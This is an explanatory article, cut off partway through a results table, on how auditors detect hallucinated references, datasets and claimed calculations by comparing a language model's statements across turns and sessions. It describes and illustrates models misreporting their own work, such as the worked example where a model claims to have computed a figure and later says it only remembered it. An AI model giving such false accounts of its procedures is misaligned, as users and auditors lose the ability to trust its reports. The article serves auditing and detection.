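# Detecting hallucinated sources by comparing what a language model says about them across a conversation

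## What a provenance claim is and what comparing two of them can show

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are interfaces to such models. Their answers often include a statement of where information came from, such as a paper, a dataset, or a calculation that the model supposedly ran. Sometimes the paper does not exist, or the calculation never happened.

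An auditor can test a provenance claim using only the model, by asking about the source again, later in the same conversation or in a new one, and comparing the answers. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this on book and article titles in computer science in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They compare invented references to the fruit fly in biology, because both are common, easy to recognise and therefore useful for studying a wider problem.

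### Hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither its training data nor the material in its context supports it. Researchers have also used the word more narrowly. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source text, and summarisation research then extended it to any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one.

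Hallucination is different from factual error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked where the most recent Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but the training data support it, so the model has not hallucinated. A model can also hallucinate by inventing something that turns out to be true.

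For references, the two notions are nearly the same. Agrawal and colleagues found it quite rare for a model to generate a title that exists but was absent from the training data. Checking whether a title exists can therefore replace checking the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect for a commercial model. Agrawal and colleagues checked with an exact-match web search, reasoning that publishers want people to find their titles.

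### Sources, datasets and procedures

A provenance claim is a model's statement about where information came from or how the model obtained a result. Many such claims name a published source. For instance, GPT-4 gave Agrawal and colleagues the invented title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which resembles the title of a well-known textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Such a claim is false if the work does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it.

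Other claims name a dataset. Suppose a model presents a table of unemployment rates and says the figures come from the 2022 wave of a national labour survey. The survey and its 2022 wave may both exist, but the published file may not contain those figures. Datasets come in versions and subsets that are often loosely named, so an auditor has to establish which file the model means before testing the claim.

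A claim about a procedure is a claim that an event happened. For example, "I fitted a regression to the 412 rows and the coefficient was 0.31" is true only if software fitted that regression during the session. A library catalogue can't be used to check this. The claim could be false even if the coefficient is correct, since the model might have guessed the number or copied it from earlier in the conversation.

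"According to this paper" can mean that the paper supports the statement, but it can also be a procedural claim that the model took the statement from the paper. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with the example of a model that is given a document and asked for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" whether the document gives the capital of France or only the capital of Canada, because it could have answered from training alone. An auditor can check whether the document supports the answer by reading the document, but usually can't tell from the text alone whether the model used it, because that depends on the model's computation.

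### Turns, sessions and questions

A turn is one message in a conversation, and a question and its answer make a round. A fresh session is a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answers. (A chat product that carries notes over from past conversations does not provide one unless the auditor switches that feature off.)

A direct question asks whether the claim is true, as in "Is there a paper entitled *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey*?" An indirect question is an open question about a detail that follows from the claim, such as who wrote the paper. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with this title. Their sample answers to the direct question are all "yes", but two of their sample answers to the indirect question have no name in common. One lists Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and the other lists Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff.

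The idea comes from police interviewing, where officers are advised to question people separately and ask them to describe what they saw rather than confirm a detail. The hypothesis was that a model would find it easier to repeat "yes" about an invented paper than to name the same invented authors several times.

### What the model has to go on

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts text better. This process doesn't require the model to store a fact together with the name of the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge and say this is because standard training practice neglects attribution.

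To supply what was missing, they built 100,000 short documents from facts about fictitious people, gave each document an identifier, and continued training a model on the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of the supporting document. Afterwards the model could often cite the right document, even when that document had not been used in the question stage.

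*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real text, including Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. Attaching a title to the end of each document helped a model cite passages it had memorised word for word, but the model rarely learned to link a paraphrased fact to the right title. Training on many restatements of each fact raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the questions much better than the small models but cited less reliably than the specially trained ones, so knowing an answer is a separate ability from knowing its source.

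An ordinary model can still recall a lot about famous works. A standard textbook's title appears next to its authors' names in thousands of places, and the model learns the pairing like any other. This knowledge about the book doesn't include a record that any particular fact came from it.

The second thing a model can draw on is the text of the conversation: the user's messages, any documents supplied, and its own earlier answers. If it has tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, their results also enter this text, but they may not stay there. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that coding systems such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save space by discarding some tool outputs and reasoning traces or moving them to outside storage. A model asked about its calculation twenty turns later may have to answer after the calculation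 has been removed from the text.

Within a conversation, a model can also draw on its key-value cache, the intermediate results it stores while processing text and uses when producing later words. Afendulev and colleagues had four open models answer a factual question with a document present, then altered this cache before asking whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing the document's entries, or replacing them with another document's, never changed the reply. Copying in the entries for the question and answer from a different run, where both were worded identically, changed the reply every time to the source that fitted the other run.

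A model's account of its source can depend on traces of how it produced the answer, and a fresh session without the earlier exchange has no such traces. The account can still be inaccurate. The experimenters offered only two possible replies and kept only the runs in which the unaltered model had given the expected one. They did not determine whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that the document was available. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read from a model's internal states whether it is relying on the prompt or on its training, but even a correct reading does not guarantee that the answer is right. An auditor using a chat window cannot see these internal states.

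### What follows from a contradiction, and from agreement

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. If a model attributes the communication-complexity survey to Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one session and to Rao and Yehudayoff in the next, at least one attribution is false. The contradiction does not show which one, and both may be false.

A contradiction between two answers also does not prove that the source is invented. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a model may be able to generate a real title without having the paper's authors encoded in its weights, in which case it will guess them. Likewise, a model that says its regression used 412 rows in one answer and 398 in another has made at least one false statement about the data, but it may well have run the regression. Inferring fabrication from a contradiction is therefore a judgement of probability, and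 the inference is stronger the more likely the model would be to get that detail right if the source were real.

Two matching statements can both be false, since a model can give the same wrong answer each time. To find out which of two conflicting statements is true, or whether two matching ones are, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model's answers. A bibliographic database shows whether the cited work was published. An execution log, in which the software around the model records tool calls, opened files and returned results, shows whether the claimed procedure took place.

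### Why agreement is still evidence

Suppose the auditor asks who wrote a paper, and the model gives author list $i$ with probability $p_i$. Two independent answers both name list $i$ with probability $p_i^2$. Adding up over all the lists gives the probability that the two answers agree:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use a closely related measure for multiple-choice questions. They define self-consistency as the probability that the model selects the same option for two randomly chosen versions of a prompt.

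If a model gives the correct author list for a real paper with probability 0.9, two independent answers are both correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They could also match on a wrong list, which adds at most 0.01, depending on how the wrong answers are spread. If the model gives one of ten author lists for an invented paper, each with probability 0.1, two independent answers match with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. A match is therefore about eight times as likely for the real paper. The gap widens with three independent answers, which all match with probability at least 0.729 for the real paper and 0.01 for the invented one.

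This is the arithmetic behind Agrawal and colleagues' intuition that similar answers suggest the source appeared in the model's training data. Their own score also gives partial credit when two author lists share only some names. They collected three answers per title and had the model estimate how much each pair of lists overlapped.

The formula also shows why indirect questions are more useful for this purpose. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, two of its answers agree half the time. If it answers "yes" to 90% of such questions, whatever the title, they agree with probability 0.82, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the paper.

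The sum of squares measures how concentrated the answers are. If two independent answers agree with probability $A$, the model's most frequent answer, true or false, has a probability between $A$ and $\sqrt{A}$. For $A$ = 0.81, that is between 0.81 and 0.90. The ten equally likely lists are an assumption about how models invent things, and it fails when a fabricated title strongly suggests one author. Ganesh and colleagues similarly found that the automatic hallucination detection scores they tested separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones more reliably than correct answers from incorrect ones.

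"Independent" here means only that the model draws the second answer afresh from the same probabilities. Most models have a setting, the temperature, that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At zero, the model picks the most probable next word each time, so repeated answers to the same question will usually match even when the model is very uncertain. Two sessions also share the same weights and any mistakes stored in them, unlike two witnesses, who have separate memories.

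### Why the calculation fails within one conversation

In a single conversation, the model gives its second answer with the first already in its context. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's first answer is list $i$, and $r_i$ the probability that it then gives list $i$ again. The probability of agreement is $\sum_i p_i r_i$. If the model repeats its first answer 95% of the time, whatever that answer is, the probability of agreement is 0.95 for both the remembered paper and the invented one. Two matching answers therefore don't help the auditor tell which kind of paper it is.

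An experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gives an idea of how strong this pull can be. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then invited the model to reconsider in a second message, which showed either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice supposedly from another model that agreed, disagreed or was blank.

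Averaged over all the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, which is the condition closest to an auditor asking again. These were two-option questions about geography, so the percentages may not carry over to author lists, but the direction of the effect is a reason not to count repeated answers as confirmation.

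In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer presented as its own. The model abandoned that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its real, correct one. It was therefore not merely copying, and a model can depart from an earlier statement when the question is easy enough to make the error plain. With an invented reference, the model may have no stored fact that exposes the error, and its earlier answer is then the most specific information available.

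Longer conversations show the same dependence. Huang and colleagues, working with real chat logs and four models including GPT-5.2, describe "context pollution", in which errors and hallucinations from earlier answers spread into later ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses one method of data analysis and later asks for a different method. The model introduces a bug when it can see the earlier code, because it carries over a setting that does not belong in the new method, but it writes correct code when it cannot see the earlier code. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states that, on tasks a user explains bit by bit, a model is on average less likely to respond correctly when it sees its own earlier answers along with the user's messages than when it sees the user's messages alone.

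Keeping the model's earlier answers in the conversation can still help, since some follow-up questions make no sense without them. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, removing the model's past answers modestly lowered the rated quality of its responses. An auditor faces the same difficulty, because a question such as "who wrote the second paper you listed?" can't be understood without the list. To ask it in a fresh session, the auditor has to include the paper's title.

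## Recording the claims and judging whether two conflict

A single reply may give a dataset's name, date and sample size and describe a calculation. The next reply may repeat some of these claims and change others. To compare the two replies, an auditor needs a table with one claim per row.

### Splitting the answers into claims

One sentence can contain several claims, some of them only implied. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking conversations against documents, splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into a claim about embroidery and a claim about what the assistant knew. Similarly, "when I reran the 2021 data, the share was still 31%" implies that the model had run the data before, and that claim needs its own row.

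Lewis and colleagues split each reply as a whole, because splitting it sentence by sentence lost claims that were implied or depended on a pronoun. In their tests, FActScore, an older method that also breaks text into claims, was 4.4% to 11.7% less accurate when it split replies into sentences first. People also differ over where one claim ends. Three linguistics students started from the same automatic split and could edit it, and any two of their final lists shared on average 75% of the claims that appeared in either. Two auditors should agree on which claims get a row before they start labelling.

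Each row records the turn number, the source or dataset named, its date, the sample size, the method, and whether the model says it looked the information up, computed it or remembered it. The last entry shows which claims could be checked against an execution log. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which classifies hallucinations in systems of several cooperating models, calls it a procedural hallucination when a model claims to have completed a step that is missing from the record.

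The table should also include what the user said. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for legal chatbots that flagged an email address as invented, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. The table can omit advice and hypothetical statements ("a sample of 5,000 would be better"). *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), an automatic scorer for long conversations, labels each extracted claim as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothesis, and generally compares only claims of the same kind.

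### A worked conversation

The following conversation and the survey in it are invented. A user asks what share of part-time workers want longer hours. The model answers 31%, citing the 2021 wave of the Northern Work Survey. It adds that the wave covered 4,812 adults, and says it calculated the share from the public data file. The user asks how the survey reached people. The model says it has looked at the technical notes, and that interviewers telephoned the whole sample of about 4,800 adults between March and June 2021.

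In the third round, the user asks about people who did not respond. The model says that the sample size in its first answer was wrong and should be 4,182, and that all respondents filled in an online questionnaire. Finally, the user asks where the 31% appears in print. The model says it remembers the number from the survey's summary report and did not calculate it, but cannot give the page. The user's questions also count as turns, so the model's four replies are turns 2, 4, 6 and 8.

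| Claim | Turn | Source or dataset | Date | Sample size | Method | Looked, computed or remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The 31% comes from the 2021 wave | 2 | Northern Work Survey | 2021 | – | – | – |
| B. The wave covered 4,812 adults | 2 | Northern Work Survey | 2021 | 4,812 | – | – |
| C. The model calculated the 31% | 2 | Public data file | 2021 | – | Calculation | Computed |
| D. The wave covered about 4,800 adults | 4 | Technical notes | 2021 | About 4,800 | – | Looked |
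| E. Interviews ran from March to June | 4 | Technical notes | March–June 2021 | – | – | Looked |
| F. Interviewers telephoned everyone | 4 | Technical notes | 2021 | – | Telephone | Looked |
| G. The wave covered 4,182 adults, and 4,812 was wrong | 6 | – | – | 4,182 | – | – |
| H. All respondents answered online | 6 | – | – | – | Online form | – |
| I. The model remembers the 31% and did no calculation | 8 | Summary report | – | – | None | Remembered |
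| J. The model cannot give the page | 8 | Summary report | – | – | – | – |

Ten rows make 45 possible pairs, but in most pairs the two rows concern different things. The auditor compares only rows that describe the same property of the same source, or the same act by the model.

### Labelling the pairs

Two claims agree if they have the same meaning, allowing for differences in wording and rounding. The later claim adds detail if it contains new information and both claims can be true. It is a correction if the model openly withdraws or amends the earlier claim. Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true and the model has withdrawn neither. A reply is a refusal to answer if it gives no information when the model is asked about the earlier claim.

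| Pair | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | Agreement | 4,812 to the nearest hundred is 4,800 |
| A and E | Added detail | March to June 2021 lies within 2021 |
| B and G | Correction | The model openly withdraws 4,812 |
| F and H | Contradiction | The same people cannot all have answered only by telephone and only online |
| C and I | Contradiction | The model first claims a calculation and later denies it, without mentioning the change |
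| I and J | Refusal to answer | The model names a report but no page |

The label for F and H depends on the words "everyone" and "all". If the model had said only that interviewers telephoned people and that respondents filled in an online form, the survey might have used both methods, and the second claim would be added detail. Shil and Samui build this distinction into their scorer by marking each property as exclusive (only one value is possible) or additive (several values can hold together). For example, a survey wave has one total sample size but may have several funders.

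An expression of doubt can be hard to classify. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instructs a model to sort replies to a challenge into maintaining, retracting and correcting. Adding detail counts as maintaining the original statement, and "I'm not sure" with nothing more counts as retracting it. In the audit table, "I'm not sure 4,812 is right" likewise counts as a correction without a replacement value. "I don't know the page" counts as a refusal, because the model had never given a page number to withdraw.

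A correction differs from a contradiction because the model withdraws one of the conflicting claims. After turn 6, the model's stated sample size is 4,182, and it has withdrawn its earlier figure, including the rounded version in turn 4. The survey method is still contradictory, because the model has said that people answered by telephone and that they answered online, and has withdrawn neither claim. An audit that scored both cases as contradictions would penalise a model for admitting an error, but not one that repeated an invented sample size in every reply.

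The auditor should still count corrections, and the corrected statement may itself be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) defines a retraction as a model's immediate acknowledgement that its answer was wrong or incomplete, whatever it says afterwards, and measures retractions in two ways:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

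Precision falls below 1 whenever a model retracts a correct answer. The figure of 4,182 therefore needs checking as much as 4,812 did.

Sometimes a claim changes because the user asked for something different. If the user asks for the 2022 wave instead, a new sample size is neither a correction nor a contradiction. Shil and Samui's scorer looks for phrases such as "change that to" and leaves the replaced claim out of that comparison.

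### Classifiers that compare two sentences

An auditor can label one conversation by hand but needs software to label hundreds. The oldest kind is the natural language inference classifier, a model trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction or neutral. Two claims agree if each entails the other. If only one entails the other, it adds detail, as "The interviews ran from March to June 2021" does to "the interviews took place in 2021". The neutral label covers other new details and refusals.

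These classifiers have no label for a correction. Given only "the wave covered 4,812 adults" and "the wave covered 4,182 adults", a classifier that works properly will label the pair a contradiction even if the second corrects the first, so the auditor has to remove corrections before running it.

Shil and Samui argue that such classifiers have trouble with pairs that differ only in a number, such as water boiling at 100°C and at 90°C, because the many shared words dominate the comparison. They expect similar trouble with opposite claims that are worded differently ("increases" and "reduces") and with conflicting statements separated by more text than the classifier can read. Their own scorer uses a language model to extract the claims, then applies fixed rules to them. They report that its scores match human judgements more closely than those of existing evaluators.

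Anaokar and colleagues tested two detectors designed for single answers on 115 legal chats averaging about seven turns. HHEM 2.1, which relies partly on natural language inference, found 98% of the hallucinations, but only 28% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 43.5 out of 100. LettuceDetect, which looks for unsupported words, scored 46.5. Many of the false alarms were suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks.

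HalluDetect, which adds a summary of the earlier conversation and discards minor findings, scored 68.9 using GPT-4o mini. The comparison may favour it because the annotators worked from its output when they marked the chats. All three systems compared answers with retrieved legal documents, so the scores reflect how they handle conversational text, not how well they compare two claims by the same model.

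### A second model as judge

An auditor can instead ask a second language model to judge whether two statements, or a whole conversation, are consistent. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simplest version. The judge reads an earlier statement and a later one, then returns 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. The paper uses a language model rather than a trained classifier because a classifier may miss subtle contradictions.

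The choice of judge makes a large difference. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about scientific papers, medical abstracts and company reports, and put a single flaw into one turn of one conversation in each pair. In one kind of flaw, a later reply contradicts an earlier correct claim by changing a qualifier. A judge's answer counted as correct only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

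Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges the way chess federations rate players, with the conversation pairs as opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. On this scale, if the weakest judge had a 1% chance of solving a pair, the strongest would have about a 91% chance. The ratings combine all seven kinds of flaw, so they do not measure how often a judge catches a self-contradiction.

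Claude Opus 4.7 was a less accurate judge than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and none of four revised prompts brought it up to the same accuracy. Judges also did better on conversations they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations and seventh on Opus 4.7's, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. This is a reason not to use the audited model as its own judge.

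### VISTA: checking claim by claim

VISTA divides the judge's work into steps. A model splits a reply into claims, using the earlier conversation to resolve pronouns. It then compares each claim with a reference document and with a store of claims from earlier turns, and marks the claim as verified or unverifiable. It labels each unverifiable claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions) or an abstention. Verified and out-of-scope claims go into the store for the next turn.

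Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a single-prompt judge on four sets of conversations, using eight models. Each method had to decide whether a reply contained anything the evidence did not support. With GPT-5, VISTA correctly classified 87.2% of the replies in the BEGIN dataset, against 71.0% for FActScore and 70.0% for the judge. On FaithDial the figures were 79.5%, 67.0% and 64.7%. The gains were smaller on AIS (60.2% against 59.2% and 57.4%) and on FADE (63.4% against 59.9% and 59.5%). The single-prompt judge did slightly better than VISTA in two of the 32 comparisons, both with Llama 70B.

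These scores mostly measure agreement with a document. When Lewis and colleagues removed the store of earlier claims, accuracy on FaithDial with the DeepSeek model went from 81.70% to 81.74%. A separate test on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier turn, is closer to the audit's task. It gave these F1 scores:

| Model doing the checking | VISTA | VISTA with the full conversation | Full conversation, no stored claims | Single-prompt judge |
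|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Standard VISTA does badly here because it compares claims without the surrounding conversation. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant's brother who lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. Taken alone, the two claims could describe two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. The same problem arises when a claim table contains "the survey" and the conversation has mentioned two surveys.

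The stored claims helped every model, though GPT-5 gained only one point from them and did best with a single prompt. Llama's F1 of 67.0 is barely above the 66.7 that results from flagging every dialogue in an evenly divided set. For an audit, it seems sensible to give a strong judge both the full conversation and the claim table.

GPT-5's single-prompt result means it caught 87% of the contradictory dialogues and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. Contradictions are much rarer in ordinary use. If 20 conversations in 1,000 contained one, a judge with these error rates would catch about 17 and wrongly flag about 78, so a person would need to read the flagged pairs.

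VISTA is also limited for this purpose because it discards claims that lack evidence, and an invented reference will usually lack it. If the model later gives the reference a different author, the store no longer contains the first version, and only a judge that reads the conversation can detect the conflict. An auditor's table should keep every provenance claim, including those without evidence.

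Lewis and colleagues tested how well VISTA detects refusals on a dataset of single requests and replies. VISTA, with DeepSeek-V3, correctly classified 90.6% of the replies as abstaining or not.

### Linking turns that mention the same things

*Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) replaces the claim list with a network. Each turn is a point in the network, represented by a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The program links each turn to the next, and to any other turn that names the same person, place or other entity, however far apart they are. It then updates each turn's numbers using those of the turns linked to it. Finally, it combines all the turns into one summary, weighting some more than others, and predicts one of six categories, such as factual, reasoning error or incoherence.

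Rathore and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of DiaHalu, a collection of conversations labelled for hallucinations, and tested it on the rest. Averaged over 25 runs, the standard version correctly judged whether a conversation contained a hallucination 61.3% of the time, against 43.4% for GCA, an earlier graph method. Its F1 score was lower, at 53.1 against 60.3. However, GCA is a weak baseline. If 43.4% of the conversations contained a hallucination, a detector that flagged every conversation would get almost the same scores as GCA, with an accuracy of 43.4% and an F1 of 60.5.

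A version with only the shared-entity links reached 62.2% accuracy and an F1 of 58.4. The standard version's F1 was 2 out of 100 for incoherence, the category closest to contradiction, though it had very few examples to learn from. It also classified a conversation about an invented Harvard professor as factual, although it gave heavy weight to the turns that introduced him and his work. The method is not accurate enough for an audit, but the shared-entity link is useful when checking claims by hand, because sorting the claim table by source puts the rows to compare next to each other.

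### How judges do on real conversations

Many tests of hallucination detectors use errors that researchers planted or provoked. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a test built from 400 two-round conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and only 9 with the context.

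Comparing turns would therefore have exposed few of these hallucinations. But that count comes from people who were not auditing the model, and two rounds gave the model few chances to contradict itself. Ren and colleagues also removed conversations with redacted content such as personal names, which may have excluded many that discussed authors. A chatbot could well contradict itself more often when users ask pointed follow-up questions.

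Ren and colleagues then asked six open models whether each reply contained a hallucination. The best, Qwen3 32B, caught 64.5% of the replies that did, and 63.3% of the replies it flagged were hallucinated, for an F1 of 63.9. Flagging every reply would have given an F1 of 47.8. Combining several models by majority vote did not beat the best one. When the models were given the first round as context for judging the second, Qwen3 32B's F1 rose to 64.3, while the other five models scored lower.

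The judges were mid-sized open models, and stronger ones would probably do better, but part of the difficulty is the task itself. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators labelled, their agreement was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lewis and colleagues' annotators reached 0.83 on a similar scale when they labelled single claims against a document, so labelling one claim at a time seems to be easier for people too.

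### Finding the turn where the error began

A contradiction between two turns can be detected only at the later one, so an error about the survey method in turn 4 of the worked conversation would first show at turn 6. *AgentHallu* (2026) describes two ways to have a judge find the earliest faulty step. The judge can read the whole record at once, or read it step by step and stop at the first hallucination it detects. Reading step by step suits live monitoring, but an audit of a finished conversation should use the whole record, because an error in an earlier turn may be detectable only from a later one.

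Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well 14 models could judge whether a record of an AI agent's work contained an error. An agent is a system that plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. The researchers altered real records so that the agent relied on an unsupported premise, called a tool wrongly or misreported what a tool returned. GPT-5.4 scored highest on English records, at 72.4%. On Chinese records, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and the other 13 models scored between 45% and 55%, about what guessing would give.

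When judges flagged a record as containing an error, they also had to name the earliest faulty step. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it correctly in 76.2% of English cases. The best location score on Chinese records, 68.1%, came from a model that judged correctly whether an error was present only 46.1% of the time. These records include the tools' output, which the judge can check the agent's statements against, but ordinary chat transcripts usually lack this output.

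Scoring only exact matches can hide near misses. *DialFork* (2026) tests detectors on dialogues that depart from the intended procedure at a known turn, and measures how many turns the detector's guess is from that turn. A useful detector has to beat the average error of 5.64 turns that came from always guessing the first turn.

### Paraphrase, rounding and two versions of one paper

Both people and programs misjudge paraphrases. A program that compares wording may treat "the response rate rose" and "the response rate fell" as nearly the same, and "postal survey" and "questionnaire sent by mail" as different. It may also merge two sources with similar names. Shil and Samui's scorer counts two names as the same thing if their similarity is at least 0.80, so a survey and its similarly named supplement could become one entry with two sample sizes that seem to conflict. The auditor should write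 out the full name of every source before comparing its properties.

An approximate number can stand for a range. If the model rounded to the nearest hundred, "about 4,800" covers 4,750 to 4,850, which includes 4,812 but not 4,182. Shil and Samui's scorer doesn't allow for rounding. If it paired the two sample-size claims, its rule for unequal numbers would treat 4,812 and 4,800 as a conflict with confidence 0.92 and cap the reply's quality score at 0.40 out of 1. Two different exact numbers can also both be right if they count different things, such as everyone interviewed and everyone left after exclusions.

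Research papers often exist in several versions, with different dates, titles, author lists or sample sizes. The preprint of *VISTA* dates from 2025, and a conference accepted it for 2026, so a model that gives 2025 in one answer and 2026 in another has not contradicted itself. A change of title is harder to judge. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 work by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang called *Why language models hallucinate*. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by the same four people called *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An auditor cannot tell from these two references alone whether they are one work or two, and should leave such a pair unlabelled until they have looked up both.

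## Questioning the model again in the same conversation

A model often mentions a source only once, so an auditor has to ask more questions to get a second statement to compare with the first. Asking in the same conversation is easiest because the earlier text shows which source the auditor means. But everything earlier in the conversation, including the auditor's own wording, can affect each new answer.

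### Choosing and ordering the questions

A neutral question gives no hint of whether the auditor believes the claim. "How did the survey collect its answers?" is neutral, whereas "Are you sure it used the telephone?" expresses doubt and "Great, who ran the telephone interviews?" expresses belief. The auditor should ask open questions before yes-or-no questions, because a "yes" commits the model to a position before it has given any details.

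The most useful questions are about details that neither the auditor nor the model has mentioned yet. The model can't copy these details from the conversation, and the question should not supply them. If the auditor asks whether the response rate was about 60% and the model agrees, the 60% came from the auditor. At the end, the auditor repeats the first question in its original words.

Take the invented survey from the worked conversation. In its first answer, the model said that 31% of part-time workers want longer hours, and cited the 2021 wave of the Northern Work Survey, with 4,812 adults. An auditor could continue like this:

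| Round | Question | Earlier claims to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | How did the survey collect its answers? | None yet |
| 3 | How many part-time workers answered, and how many of them wanted longer hours? | The 31% and the 4,812 |
| 4 | How did you arrive at the 31%? | The source given in round 1 |
| 5 | Which documents describe the survey's methods? | The method given in round 2 |
| 6 | Does a published report contain the 31%? | The answer in round 4 |
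| 7 | What share of part-time workers want longer hours, and where does the figure come from? | All earlier answers |

Suppose the model replies in round 3 that 1,200 part-time workers answered and 444 of them wanted longer hours. That makes 37%, which conflicts with the 31% it gave earlier, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. If the model repeats 31% in round 7, the auditor learns little, because that figure is already in the conversation. The auditor would learn more from a different figure.

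Much of this advice comes from research on interviewing suspects. Around 2000, the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars in repeated interviews try to repeat a prepared story, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, leaving out some details and adding others. A false account can therefore be at least as consistent as a true one.

Unexpected questions can help expose a prepared lie. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs about a restaurant lunch. Some pairs had eaten the lunch together, and others had only agreed to say they had. The liars' answers matched each other less well than the honest pairs' answers did, but only when the questions were unexpected, such as a request to draw the restaurant's layout. Using these answers, the researchers could correctly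 classify up to 80% of people as lying or honest.

Unlike a suspect with a prepared story, a language model may not intend to deceive anyone. But within a single conversation it can repeat its earlier answers, true or false, much as a suspect repeats that story. Word-for-word repetition is therefore not a sign that an answer is true, and added or omitted details are not a sign that it is made up unless it conflicts with an earlier answer.

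### LM vs LM: one model cross-examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated this kind of questioning with a method based on courtroom cross-examination. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The same model can play both roles if it is given different instructions for each.

The examiner receives the claim and writes questions. The examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns. It must then reply "correct" or "incorrect". If it gives neither verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the method counts the claim as rejected.

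In one example, the examinee first claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and which other gods do. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and calls Hera a goddess of marriage. The examiner asks one more question, about Hymenaeus, and then rules the original claim incorrect.

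Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. LAMA has facts with a blank to fill in, TriviaQA has trivia questions, Natural Questions has queries from real users, and PopQA has simple facts turned into questions. The table shows the results with ChatGPT in both roles and the verdict decided by majority vote over three examinations. The last column shows the results of just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure its claim was correct.

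| Benchmark | Claims that were false | False claims the examiner rejected | Rejected claims that were false | F1 | False claims caught by asking "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 80.8 | 25.2% |
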